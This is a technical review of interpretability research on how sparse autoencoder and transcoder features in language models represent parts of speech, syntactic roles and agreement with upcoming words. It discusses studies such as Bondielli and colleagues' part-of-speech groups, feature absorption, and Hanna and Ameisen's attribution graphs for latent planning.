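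For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues trained a classifier to separate words with that tag from all other words, given the strengths of the features. A penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. They ranked the features with positive weights from largest to smallest and counted how many they needed, starting from the top, to cover the tag. If $T_c$ is the set of tokens with tag $c$ and $L_c^{(k)}$ contains the first $k$ features on the list, the coverage is

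$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(t) > 0 \text{ for some } i \in L_c^{(k)}\big].$$

Coverage is the share of the tag's tokens on which at least one of the $k$ features fires. The group for a tag is the shortest list of features with a coverage of at least 0.95.

Coverage doesn't penalise a feature for firing on the wrong words, so a feature that fired on every token would cover any tag by itself. Such a feature is unlikely to be near the top of the list, because it doesn't help the classifier, but a group can still be small simply because its features fire broadly.

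### Small groups for closed classes

Determiners, conjunctions and prepositions are closed classes, which have few words and rarely gain new ones, while nouns, verbs and adjectives are open classes, which gain new words often. The group sizes in the table follow from percentages that Bondielli and colleagues publish. The F1 scores come from a single classifier that chooses among all 17 tags. F1 combines precision (the share of words given a tag that have it) and recall (the share of words with the tag that the classifier finds).

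| Class | Part of speech | Features in group | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.96 |
| | particle | 8 | 0.88 |
| | determiner | 11 | 0.94 |
| | numeral | 12 | 0.90 |
| | preposition | 16 | 0.91 |
| | subordinating conjunction | 17 | 0.75 |
| | pronoun | 20 | 0.94 |
| | auxiliary | 28 | 0.92 |
| Open | noun | 34 | 0.90 |
| | interjection | 38 | 0.52 |
| | verb | 52 | 0.90 |
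| | proper noun | 60 | 0.83 |
| | adverb | 72 | 0.81 |
| | adjective | 81 | 0.85 |
| Other | punctuation | 7 | 0.96 |
| | symbol | 26 | 0.49 |
| | other | 82 | 0.24 |

Together the groups contain 498 different features, and 12% of these belong to more than one group. A classifier that uses only these features has an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for one that uses the whole dictionary. Replacing all 498 with random features lowers the accuracy to 0.24. That baseline is weak, because most features in a large dictionary fire rarely and a random set will often be inactive. Random features that fire as often as the originals would be a fairer comparison.

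Every closed class in the table needs fewer features than any open class. Bondielli and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in how abstract the categories are. A class with only a few invariable words needs just one feature per word. *And*, *or* and *but* make up nearly all English coordinating conjunctions, so four features could cover that class without any of them representing conjunctions in general.

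The number of different words in a class cannot be the whole explanation, though. Nouns have the largest vocabulary of any class but the fewest features of any open class. Only 34 features cover 95% of noun tokens, so at least some of them must fire on many different nouns. The pattern also depends on the layer. Bondielli and colleagues repeated part of the study at layers 2 and 15 and found almost the same total number of features (530 and 501). At layer 2, however, nouns needed only 12 features and prepositions needed 71, the reverse of the order at layer 30. Vocabulary is the same at every layer, so something else must explain the change.

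### Several groups fire on the same word

On held-out text the groups still fire on the words they should, with a recall of about 0.95 or more for most tags. They fire on many other words as well. If $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of tokens with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ fires, the distinctiveness of a tag is

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}.$$

It averages 0.27 across the 17 tags. If every group fired equally often on every tag, it would be $1/17$, or about 0.06.

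According to the paper, a distinctiveness of 1 means that a group fires only on its own category. The formula measures something slightly different, because it uses only tokens of the category $c$ and counts how many groups fire on them. For nouns, $M_{c,c}$ is 0.949 and $D$ is 0.336, so an average of 2.8 groups fire on a noun, the noun group and about two others. An average of almost ten groups fire on an interjection.

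Many of the overlaps involve words that belong to two classes. *After* and *since* can be prepositions or subordinating conjunctions, and the features for subordinating conjunctions often fire on prepositions. Verbs and nouns overlap in words like *drink*. Other overlaps seem to come from neighbouring words, since some adjective features fire on nouns even when the sentence contains no adjective.

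The groups were even less selective on short sentences that Bondielli and colleagues wrote, such as *There is a dog*, *I saw the cute cat* and *I walk*. They counted each group that fired on a word as a guess at the word's tag. Recall was 0.94 but precision was only 0.19, so about four wrong groups fired for every right one. This is partly because some features fire on whatever comes first in a text. When the researchers put *1.* in front of a sentence, features that had fired on *I* fired on the numeral instead. In a sentence of two to five words, the first word strongly affects the score.

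Overlap may also arise because features near the output describe the next word instead of the current one. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that among Gemma-2-2B features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, many of those in the last layers control the output, for instance by promoting next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A determiner feature at layer 30 of Llama could likewise indicate that a noun or adjective comes next. The word *my* would help to distinguish the two interpretations, because Universal Dependencies treats it as a pronoun, but the same kinds of words follow it as follow determiners.

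Bondielli and colleagues did not intervene on any feature, so their results show which features predict a tag but not whether Llama uses them. One could test this by weakening the determiner group at *the* and checking whether nouns become less likely as the next word. Bondielli and colleagues also used only one SAE per layer, all from one collection for one model, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the choice of SAEs.

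### The word or its part of speech?

A classifier could also succeed by recognising each word and learning its usual tag. To measure this, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word a random tag, the same one wherever it occurred, and retrained the classifier. The table compares this control with classifiers that use the real tags but different inputs. Macro F1 is the average F1 over the tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

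| Input | Tags | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features at layer 30 | random for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Features at layer 30 | real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations at layer 30 | real | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Token embeddings | real | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the gap between 0.54 and 0.88 that word identity plays a minor role. The control rules out pure memorisation, because a classifier that had only memorised words would do equally well with random tags. However, random tags also remove the advantage that similar words usually share a tag. With real tags, a classifier that has learned that *table* and *chair* are nouns can guess that *sofa* is one without any information about the sentence.

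The embedding result is stronger evidence for the same point. A classifier on embeddings matches one on the layer-30 features, even though embeddings contain no context and the one for *drink* is identical in *to drink* and *the drink*. Most English words have one tag in the great majority of their uses, so knowing the word is apparently enough for an accuracy of 0.88. The overall score is therefore no evidence that the features represent the part of speech of *drink* in a given sentence, though they may well represent its usual one.

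The raw activations at layer 30 make a third fewer errors than the embeddings, so Llama seems to represent some of the effect of context. The dictionary either misses this information or spreads it over features in a way that the classifier can't use. The embeddings and the features may also make different errors despite their equal scores. The embeddings could fail on ambiguous words and the features on rare ones. Scoring only the words that occur with more than one tag would test this. For example, *like* is a verb in *The athlete that the managers like* and a preposition in many other sentences.

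### How a noun feature can miss a noun

Even if Llama had a single direction for nouns, its SAE might not have a single feature for them. Chanin and colleagues distinguish two ways a general feature can break up. In one, called feature splitting, several narrower features each cover part of the category. For example, one SAE has separate features for words that begin with a capital *L* and words that begin with a small *l*. This does little harm, because the two together still cover the whole category. Pythia's plural features, which are divided by area of meaning, may be another example of splitting.

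In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some tokens it should cover, as when the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on *short*. Suppose that the activation at *money* is $n + w$, where $n$ is a direction for nouns and $w$ is a direction for this word, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An SAE could use a noun feature and a *money* feature, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. It could also learn one *money* feature with the direction $(n+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has fewer active features and a smaller total strength, so training for sparsity favors it. The noun feature must then be inactive on *money*, because otherwise the sum would contain $n$ twice.

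Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy experiment with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of them occurred only together with another, the SAE merged the two directions, and the more general feature went silent whenever the specific one was present. In Gemma-2-2B, the feature for *short* points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature for that letter. It also fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount. (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" in another sense, for specific concepts such as *apple* and *pear* that collapse into a shared direction for their family.)

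On this account, a feature for *money* can absorb the noun direction because *money* is always a noun, but a feature for *drink* can't, because it would also add that direction when *drink* is a verb. A general noun feature should therefore fail to fire on common, unambiguous nouns but still fire on *drink* in *the drink*. The GUM data could test this prediction. Absorption would also help explain why closed classes need so few features. If *and* is always a conjunction, its own feature can include the conjunction direction, so the dictionary doesn't need a general conjunction feature.

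Chanin and colleagues measure absorption by switching off features at the word being tested. They could not do this beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because attention has copied the information to later tokens by then. The same problem would probably arise at layer 30 of Llama. They also found more absorption in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Llama's dictionary is eight times as large as the smaller ones they tested.

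Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a remedy. They train one dictionary but require its first $m$ features to rebuild the activation on their own, for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. (Their full formula has a further auxiliary term.) The smallest set has no room for a *money* feature, so its noun feature has to fire on *money*. Their own examples include grammatical ones. They describe how a feature for punctuation marks can split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, which would fit the seven features that punctuation needs in Llama. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a feature that fired on *she*, *her*, *girl* and female names in a dictionary of 300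 features. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on *Lily*, which had a feature of its own.

Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption considerably but rebuild activations slightly less well. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that they don't guarantee the same features across training runs. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the public dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models already use Matryoshka training. Repeating the part-of-speech study on those dictionaries would show how much of the scatter across dozens of features comes from the dictionary rather than the model.

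### Features as inputs to a classifier

In Llama, a classifier on features did worse than one on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, across 113 classification tasks and mostly with Gemma-2-9B. They tested whether adding classifiers on SAE features to five standard methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. With plenty of training data, they chose the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option made the test results slightly worse. Including it also did not help when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled.

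They also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage for SAE classifiers. Using only the last token of a text, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines also used the whole text, through an attention-like weighting of its tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a more positive study had compared SAE classifiers with last-token baselines, but they don't think this difference alone explains the disagreement.

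A feature for the phrase *living room* did not transfer from English to French. It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all.

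The most favourable result for features comes from a grammar task using CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable English or not. A single feature that seems to fire on ungrammatical text reached an AUC of 0.76. Kantamneni and colleagues then used three language models to relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature matched the new labels more often than a classifier on 128 features did, and a classifier on raw activations matched them least often. This is probably because a classifier with many inputs can more easily learn the mistakes in its training labels.

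Noisy labels don't explain the general gap between SAEs and trained classifiers, however, because the gap also appears when the true features are known. On the artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the best SAEs detected the true features with an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that such tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so features are at a disadvantage whenever the researcher can name the concept in advance and label examples of it. Their strength is finding concepts that nobody has specified. This defence is fair, but it doesn't apply to parts of speech, which linguists specified long ago. Bondielli and colleagues make the more modest claim that features show how the information divides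 into parts, and they don't present SAEs as better classifiers.

For grammar, discovery would mean identifying word classes from the features, instead of measuring how well the features fit the 17 tags. Sun and colleagues partly did this with the frequently active features of Gemma-2-2B. Single parts of speech were poor predictors of when most of these features fire. A broader class of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many features in early layers. Grammarians have long called these content words, a coarser class than a part of speech. If Llama has such features too, each would fire on nouns, verbs and adjectives alike, which could explain some of the overlap between its groups.

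## Subjects, objects and phrases compared with dictionary features

The word *actor* is a noun in both *The actor will see the chef* and *The chef will see the actor*, but it is the subject of one sentence and the object of the other. A feature for subjects must therefore depend on the structure of the sentence, not just on the word. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes a way models could represent such roles. If the proposal is right, a dictionary might contain no feature for subjects even though the model represents them.

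### Binding a word to its role

If a model represented a sentence by adding one vector for each concept in it, both example sentences would get the same sum, because each contains an actor, a chef, a subject and an object. The sum would not show who saw whom. A tensor product representation avoids this problem by using a vector for each role, such as subject, and a vector for each filler, the word that occupies the role. It binds each filler to its role by multiplying every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector, then adds the results for all the role-filler pairs.

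In a small example, let *actor* be (1, 0), *chef* (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Each binding is then a table with a row for each word and a column for each role:

$$\text{actor}\otimes\text{subject} + \text{chef}\otimes\text{object} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the two nouns moves the ones to the other two cells. Multiplying the table by the subject's role vector gives the first column, (1, 0), which is the vector for *actor*. Real role vectors would not line up with the coordinate axes like this, but a similar multiplication recovers the filler as long as the role vectors are linearly independent.

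An SAE trained on such sums could learn one feature for each pair of a role and a word. Two features would rebuild either sentence perfectly. Separate features for "actor", "chef", "subject" and "object" would fail, because all four would be active in both sentences. Adding a "subject" feature to the pair features would make the code less sparse without improving the reconstruction. If every sentence has a subject, the SAE's constant $b$ can represent whatever all subjects share, because that part is the same in every sentence.

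An SAE trained on ordinary text is more likely to learn a subject feature, because most tokens are not subjects and the shared part is no longer constant. Also, 20,000 nouns in ten roles would make 200,000 noun-role pairs, more than the number of features in most dictionaries. The theory therefore explains how a subject feature could be missing but doesn't rule one out. Hanna and Mueller in fact found Pythia features that fire on subject or object nouns.

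### Role–word pairs in six models

Zhang and McCoy tested the theory on 29,645 sentences of the form *The actor will see the chef*, built from five verbs and 77 occupations that served as both subjects and objects. They trained SAEs on one vector per sentence. Three of the models were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For the three language models, the SAEs' input was the last layer's activation at the final full stop.

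They compared the features with 159 known concepts, such as "subject = actor" and "verb = see". For an ordinary SAE, they assigned each feature the concept it matched best on the training sentences. A supervised SAE had exactly 159 features and an extra term in its training loss that tied each feature to one concept. A feature's quality is its AUC for distinguishing test sentences with its concept from those without it, with ties counting as half. Chance is 50%. The table gives the average quality and the share of variance that each SAE explains.

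| Model | Ordinary: variance | Ordinary: quality | Supervised: variance | Supervised: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98% | 72.5% | 97% | 100.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99% | 92.6% | 99% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 98% | 80.8% | 96% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 94.1% | 100% | 99.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 98% | 94.0% | 99% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 97.9% | 99% | 99.5% |

The supervised results show that role–word pairs are a workable way to break up these vectors, but not that an SAE would find those pairs without supervision. The ordinary SAE for ModernBERT reconstructs its vectors slightly better than the supervised one, but its features match the concepts far less well. For the three language models, Zhang and McCoy chose the ordinary SAEs with the highest quality on validation data, which probably explains some of these SAEs' higher scores. These SAEs also keep 64 or 128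 features active per sentence, although each sentence contains only three concepts, so they are far from the neat solution in the small example.

A larger problem with the quality score is that it barely tests grammatical role. A feature that fires equally on *actor* as subject and as object would score 99.4% on "subject = actor" without representing subjects, because *actor* is the object in only one in 77 of the sentences where it is not the subject. Comparing only with sentences where *actor* is the object would fix this, since the same feature would then score 50%.

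Linear classifiers trained to name the subject or the object provide better evidence that the vectors contain grammatical roles. In the three models with published figures, these classifiers were right at least 96% of the time, whereas a classifier that could detect only which two nouns were present would be right about half the time.

In another experiment, Zhang and McCoy tested whether the same role vector works for new words. They fitted role and filler vectors to the embedding models' outputs, leaving out all sentences with any of seven nouns as subject or seven others as object. The fitted vectors explained 97% of the variance on ordinary test sentences and 95% on sentences with the missing combinations. These models seem to represent a new subject much as they represent familiar ones, as a general category should. In a tensor product, however, the category corresponds to a set of directions,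 one for each possible filler, while an SAE feature has only one direction.

The sum of three bound pairs fits the language models less well, explaining only 64–74% of the variance, but it does seem to capture something these models use. Zhang and McCoy tested this on prompts like *The linguist will see the student. The student will be seen by the*, where the next word should be *linguist*. They changed the activations by the difference that the fitted vectors predict between two subjects. This had almost the same effect on the model's answer as using activations from a real second prompt (a correlation above 0.999 across layers and positions). They did not intervene on any SAE feature, so it is unknown whether the features have such an effect.

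The subject is the first noun in all the fitted sentences, so "first noun" would explain these results just as well as "subject". A question such as *Which chef will the actor see?* would distinguish the two explanations, because its object comes before its subject.

### Sentence pairs for syntactic phenomena

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched for features of 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The syntactic ones include direct objects, clauses as subjects, relative clauses, appositives, coordination and the passive. For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentence pairs in which a small edit removes the phenomenon and changes the meaning as little as possible. To remove the linking verb *be*, for example, they changed *My grandmother was a nurse* to *My grandmother worked as a nurse*.

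They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE for each of its 32 layers, and counted a feature as on or off in each sentence according to a threshold. They then computed two probabilities:

$$\text{PS} = P(\text{on with} \mid \text{off without}), \qquad \text{PN} = P(\text{off without} \mid \text{on with}).$$

"With" and "without" refer to the sentences in each pair that contain and lack the phenomenon. PS (sufficiency) measures how often adding the phenomenon switches the feature on, and PN (necessity) measures how often removing it switches the feature off. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. GPT-4o inspected the ten highest-scoring features and rejected those whose activations did not fit the phenomenon.

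Syntax had the highest average score of the four areas studied, 0.82 for English and 0.86 for Chinese, while morphology had the lowest, 0.75 and 0.64. These averages are biased upward because Jing and colleagues picked the best of tens of thousands of features per layer and scored them on the same sentences. The formula also excludes pairs in which the feature fires only on the sentence without the phenomenon. If a feature fires only on the sentence with the phenomenon in 10 pairs and only on the sentence without it in the other 40, both PS and PN are 1, even though the feature fires four times as often without the phenomenon. GPT-4o's inspection might catch such a feature.

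Word identity is again the main difficulty. Replacing *was* with *worked as* removes a word as well as a construction, so a feature for the word *was* would get a perfect score on that pair. An edit that removes a relative clause usually also removes *that* or *who*. Jing and colleagues found that features for the passive were most active in layers 0 to 2, where a model has combined little context. This would fit a response to local cues such as *was* followed by a participle.

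They did test three features on similar constructions. One of them, for intransitive verbs (verbs without an object), fired on 74 of 80 sentences with these verbs and on none of the 80 sentences for each of four other verb types, including transitive verbs. The feature might detect missing objects, or it might only respond to verbs like *sleep* that never take one. Comparing *She ate* with *She ate the soup* would be more informative because the verb is the same. A feature that represents the missing object would have to fire on a token after *ate*, since the text up to the verb doesn't show whether an object will follow.

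Jing and colleagues report intervening on only one syntactic feature, the one for linking verbs. GPT-4o judged whether these verbs became more or less prominent in 50 outputs. Raising the feature's strength to 10 made them more prominent in 52% of outputs, compared with 24% for random features. Setting it to zero made them less prominent in 48%, compared with 40% for random features, a small difference for 50 outputs. One text written at the high setting contains *It should be airy and bright and airy*, so the feature may only promote the word *be*. Direct objects and relative clauses also have high-scoring features, but Jing and colleagues did not test what those features do.

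Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, asked whether features detect broken grammatical relations. They used BLiMP, which pairs grammatical English sentences with ungrammatical ones and covers 13 phenomena, including agreement and the placement of question words. In six models, they selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and set them to zero. If these features detect violations, this should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones.

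For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by an average of 0.26 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Removing random features had almost no effect on either. The chosen features therefore affect the model's predictions but are not specific to agreement errors. Across all models and phenomena, only one phenomenon in GPT-2 met all of Hardy and Padó's criteria with statistical significance. They point out that the dictionary or their selection method may be at fault instead of the model, for instance if other features have absorbed the relevant information.

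### What a treebank test would have to control for

No published study seems to have compared dictionary features with the dependency relations or constituents in a treebank, as Bondielli and colleagues did with parts of speech. The linguistic studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey cover other topics, such as tense, writing systems and the language of a text. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) came close with small transformers trained on an artificial grammar with subject–verb–object sentences. The grammar gives the exact structure of every sentence, but the paper compared features only with parts of speech.

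Labels written by language models are no substitute for parsed text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), one label describes a feature as firing on multi-word units such as prepositional phrases and noun phrases, but the only token listed for it is *Brothers*. Only parsed text could show whether this feature covers whole phrases.

A treebank test of subjects would need to compare the same noun in different roles, because some nouns are usually subjects and others usually objects, so a feature for a word can predict a role fairly well. The test would also need sentences where the subject is not the first noun. Otherwise, a feature that only tracks position would pass. German would be useful because it allows objects before the verb more freely than English and often marks the role on the article.

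The next word is harder to control for. A verb often follows a subject, while a full stop or a preposition often follows an object, so a feature that predicts a verb would look like a subject feature. In *The man who saw the girls left*, a verb follows the object *girls*, so a subject feature should be inactive on *girls*, while a feature that predicts a verb could be active. The treebank should contain enough sentences like this, and enough where a subject has no verb directly after it (*The girls near the car left*), to tell the two features apart.

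In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small at the last token of prompts like *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. Some features were much stronger when a particular name was the indirect object than when the same name was the subject, so they cannot be features for the name alone. But *Mary* has not yet appeared as an indirect object in this prompt. It is the likely next word, so the feature may only mean "the next word is *Mary*". Removing fifteen such features together left the model correct on 98% of prompts, so GPT-2 small does not need them to predict the name.

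Constituents would require a different score, because a feature for noun phrases should fire on every word of the phrase and stop at its end. Gemma's features that track the number of a noun phrase would be obvious candidates. One could measure how closely the stretches where a feature is active match the annotated phrases, and compare this with the match for randomly placed stretches of the same lengths. Even the best possible feature would make some errors at the right edge, because the model reads from left to right and the words so far don't always determine whether the phrase is over. For example, *The girls near the car* could be the whole phrase or could continue with *that the teacher sees*.

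If each feature represents one word in one role, a test that scores features one at a time would miss the general category of subjects, since each feature would cover only the few subjects that use its word. Training a classifier on many features at once would help, but it could learn a list of word–role pairs. Testing it on nouns absent from its training data would reveal this, because it should fail on them. A classifier trained on the raw activations might still succeed if the vectors for different nouns have enough in common. A large gap between the two classifiers would mean that the model has a general representation of subjects that the dictionary has split up by word.

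## Attribution graphs for agreement with a word not yet written

In most of the agreement sentences so far, the noun comes before the word that agrees with it, but some forms depend on a later word. The article before *accountant* has to be *an*, and the verb in *There is one dog* has to match the noun phrase that follows it. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can reliably get these forms right only if it already has some information about the later word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for that information in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used attribution graphs, which are feature circuits for single prompts, built from transcoder features instead of SAE features.

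### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended a method that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had published in 2024. Both methods avoid a difficulty with SAE circuits. An MLP applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one SAE feature on a feature after the MLP depends on everything else that is active. Marks and colleagues had to estimate such effects from gradients. A transcoder takes over the MLP's computation, so the nonlinear step happens inside its features. For an MLP with input $h$ and output $y$, it computes

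$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ contains the strengths of the features, and $f$ sets most of them to zero. Each feature reads one direction from the input (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and writes another to the output (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer.

To build a graph, researchers run the model on one prompt and replace every MLP with its transcoder. They add the error $y - \hat{y}$ back in as a fixed vector, so the output stays exactly the same. The remaining nonlinear steps are the attention pattern, which is the weights each head gives to earlier tokens, and normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each part of a layer. The researchers freeze the attention weights and scaling factors at their values on this prompt. The input to every feature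 is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the weight of the edge between them:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source, $d_s$ is the direction it writes and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ adds up all the routes from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. In an invented example, a plural-noun feature at *girls* has a strength of 4, and one head at *sees* gives *girls* an attention weight of 0.5. The head transforms the direction it copies, and the result has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction that a plural-verb feature reads. If there is no other route, the edge weight is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$.

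These weights are exact for the frozen model, but changing a feature in the real model also changes the attention and the scaling. Ameisen and colleagues made the same feature changes in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and they differed considerably more in later layers. An edge is therefore a hypothesis about the real model, which researchers test by changing the feature there.

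In a transcoder graph, a single edge can run along the residual stream past any number of layers. A signal for grammatical number that the model only carries forward therefore does not need a chain of nodes, whereas it does in Marks and colleagues' circuits.

The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens. These errors concern only MLP outputs, unlike the SAE errors in the agreement circuits. An error node has a fixed value and no incoming edges, so if it carries grammatical number, the graph can't show where that information came from. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several organisations, Hanna, Ameisen and Owen Lewis report that error nodes are often so prevalent that they prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

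An attribution graph describes one prompt, so the method needs no minimal pair and is easy to apply. But a graph for the token *an* shows what contributes to the score of *an*, and much of that score may come from features that promote *a* just as strongly. For agreement, it would be better to trace the difference between the scores of *an* and *a*, so that such features cancel out. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues, which computes these graphs for open models, has an option for this.

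### Pruning and the two kinds of transcoder

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

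They keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the smallest set of edges that accounts for 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They chose both thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary.

Keeping 80% of the influence doesn't imply a faithfulness of 0.8, because influence shares ignore the sign of each contribution. If one feature contributes +3 to a node and another contributes −1, their shares are 75% and 25%, although the second works against the first. The pruned graph could therefore keep 80% of the influence and still give a poor estimate of the model's preference between *is* and *are*. Pruning also involves no ablation, so it doesn't test how the circuit performs on its own.

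The graphs look different depending on the kind of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has a separate output direction for its own layer and every later one, so the reconstruction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k.$$

On the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, the graph built with per-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The graph built with cross-layer transcoders merged them into features in the first layer. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens without meeting an error node when they used cross-layer transcoders, and 37% when they used per-layer ones.

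The shorter, cross-layer graph can also be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this mutual strengthening, which may be part of the model's computation. It could similarly omit the growth of a plural signal from layer to layer. Cross-layer transcoders also take more memory to train because they have many output directions. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3.

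### Articles and verbs before their nouns

Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts for three choices.

| Choice | Example | Correct form | Coming word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* / *an* | Someone who handles financial records is | *an* | *accountant* | 353 with *a*, 105 with *an* |
| *is* / *are* | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | *is* | *1* | 360 in total |
| *el* / *la* | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | *el* | *pulpo* (octopus) | 223 with *el*, 188 with *la* |

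The paper treats all three as agreement, but only the last two involve a grammatical category (number and gender). The choice between *a* and *an* depends on the first sound of the next word, whatever its grammatical role, as in *an accountant* but *a good accountant*. This makes it a good test of whether the model has the next word available, but not of syntax.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to produce earlier words that fit. Decoding the later word from the activations is not enough to show latent planning, because the model might not use that information when it chooses the article.

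All models did well on *a* and *are*, the more common forms in the prompts. How often they chose the rarer forms when those were correct (recall) depended on model size.

| Parameters | Recall of *an* | Recall of *is* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 0 (always *a*) | mostly wrong |
| 4 billion | intermediate | just below chance |
| 8 billion | intermediate, higher than at 4 billion | perfect |
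| 14 billion | above 0.8 | perfect |

The small models can do the subtraction, but they don't use the result early enough to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, even the smallest model always gave the right number. It also usually gave the right number after the wrong verb, producing text like *there are 1 dog*.

The 14-billion-parameter model behaved differently after a wrong verb. If the prompt continued with *is*, it tended to write *1* even when the correct number was higher. Its stronger tendency to make the number and the verb agree led it to change the number. On the article task, the best models still wrote the intended noun after the wrong article 30% to 40% of the time.

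### Features for the coming word

In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting are active at *is*, the prompt's last word. They feed features that promote *accountant* or its first letters, which in turn feed features that promote *an*. The accounting features also fire when a text mentions accounting. They represent a word or its meaning, so they don't match any grammatical category. Only the features that promote *an* come close to representing a grammatical choice.

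It is unclear whether a single feature promotes *an* on all such prompts. Hanna and Ameisen grouped similar features by hand, as is usual with attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that this grouping can hide a lot of variety. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with *during* and found no feature active on all of them, only features that each promoted *during* on some of the prompts. Features became narrower as the dictionary grew.

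Hanna and Ameisen selected features for the coming word from those active at the last word of the prompt. A feature qualified if it promoted the coming word or the beginning of that word, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. To test the selected features, the researchers set their activations to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong.

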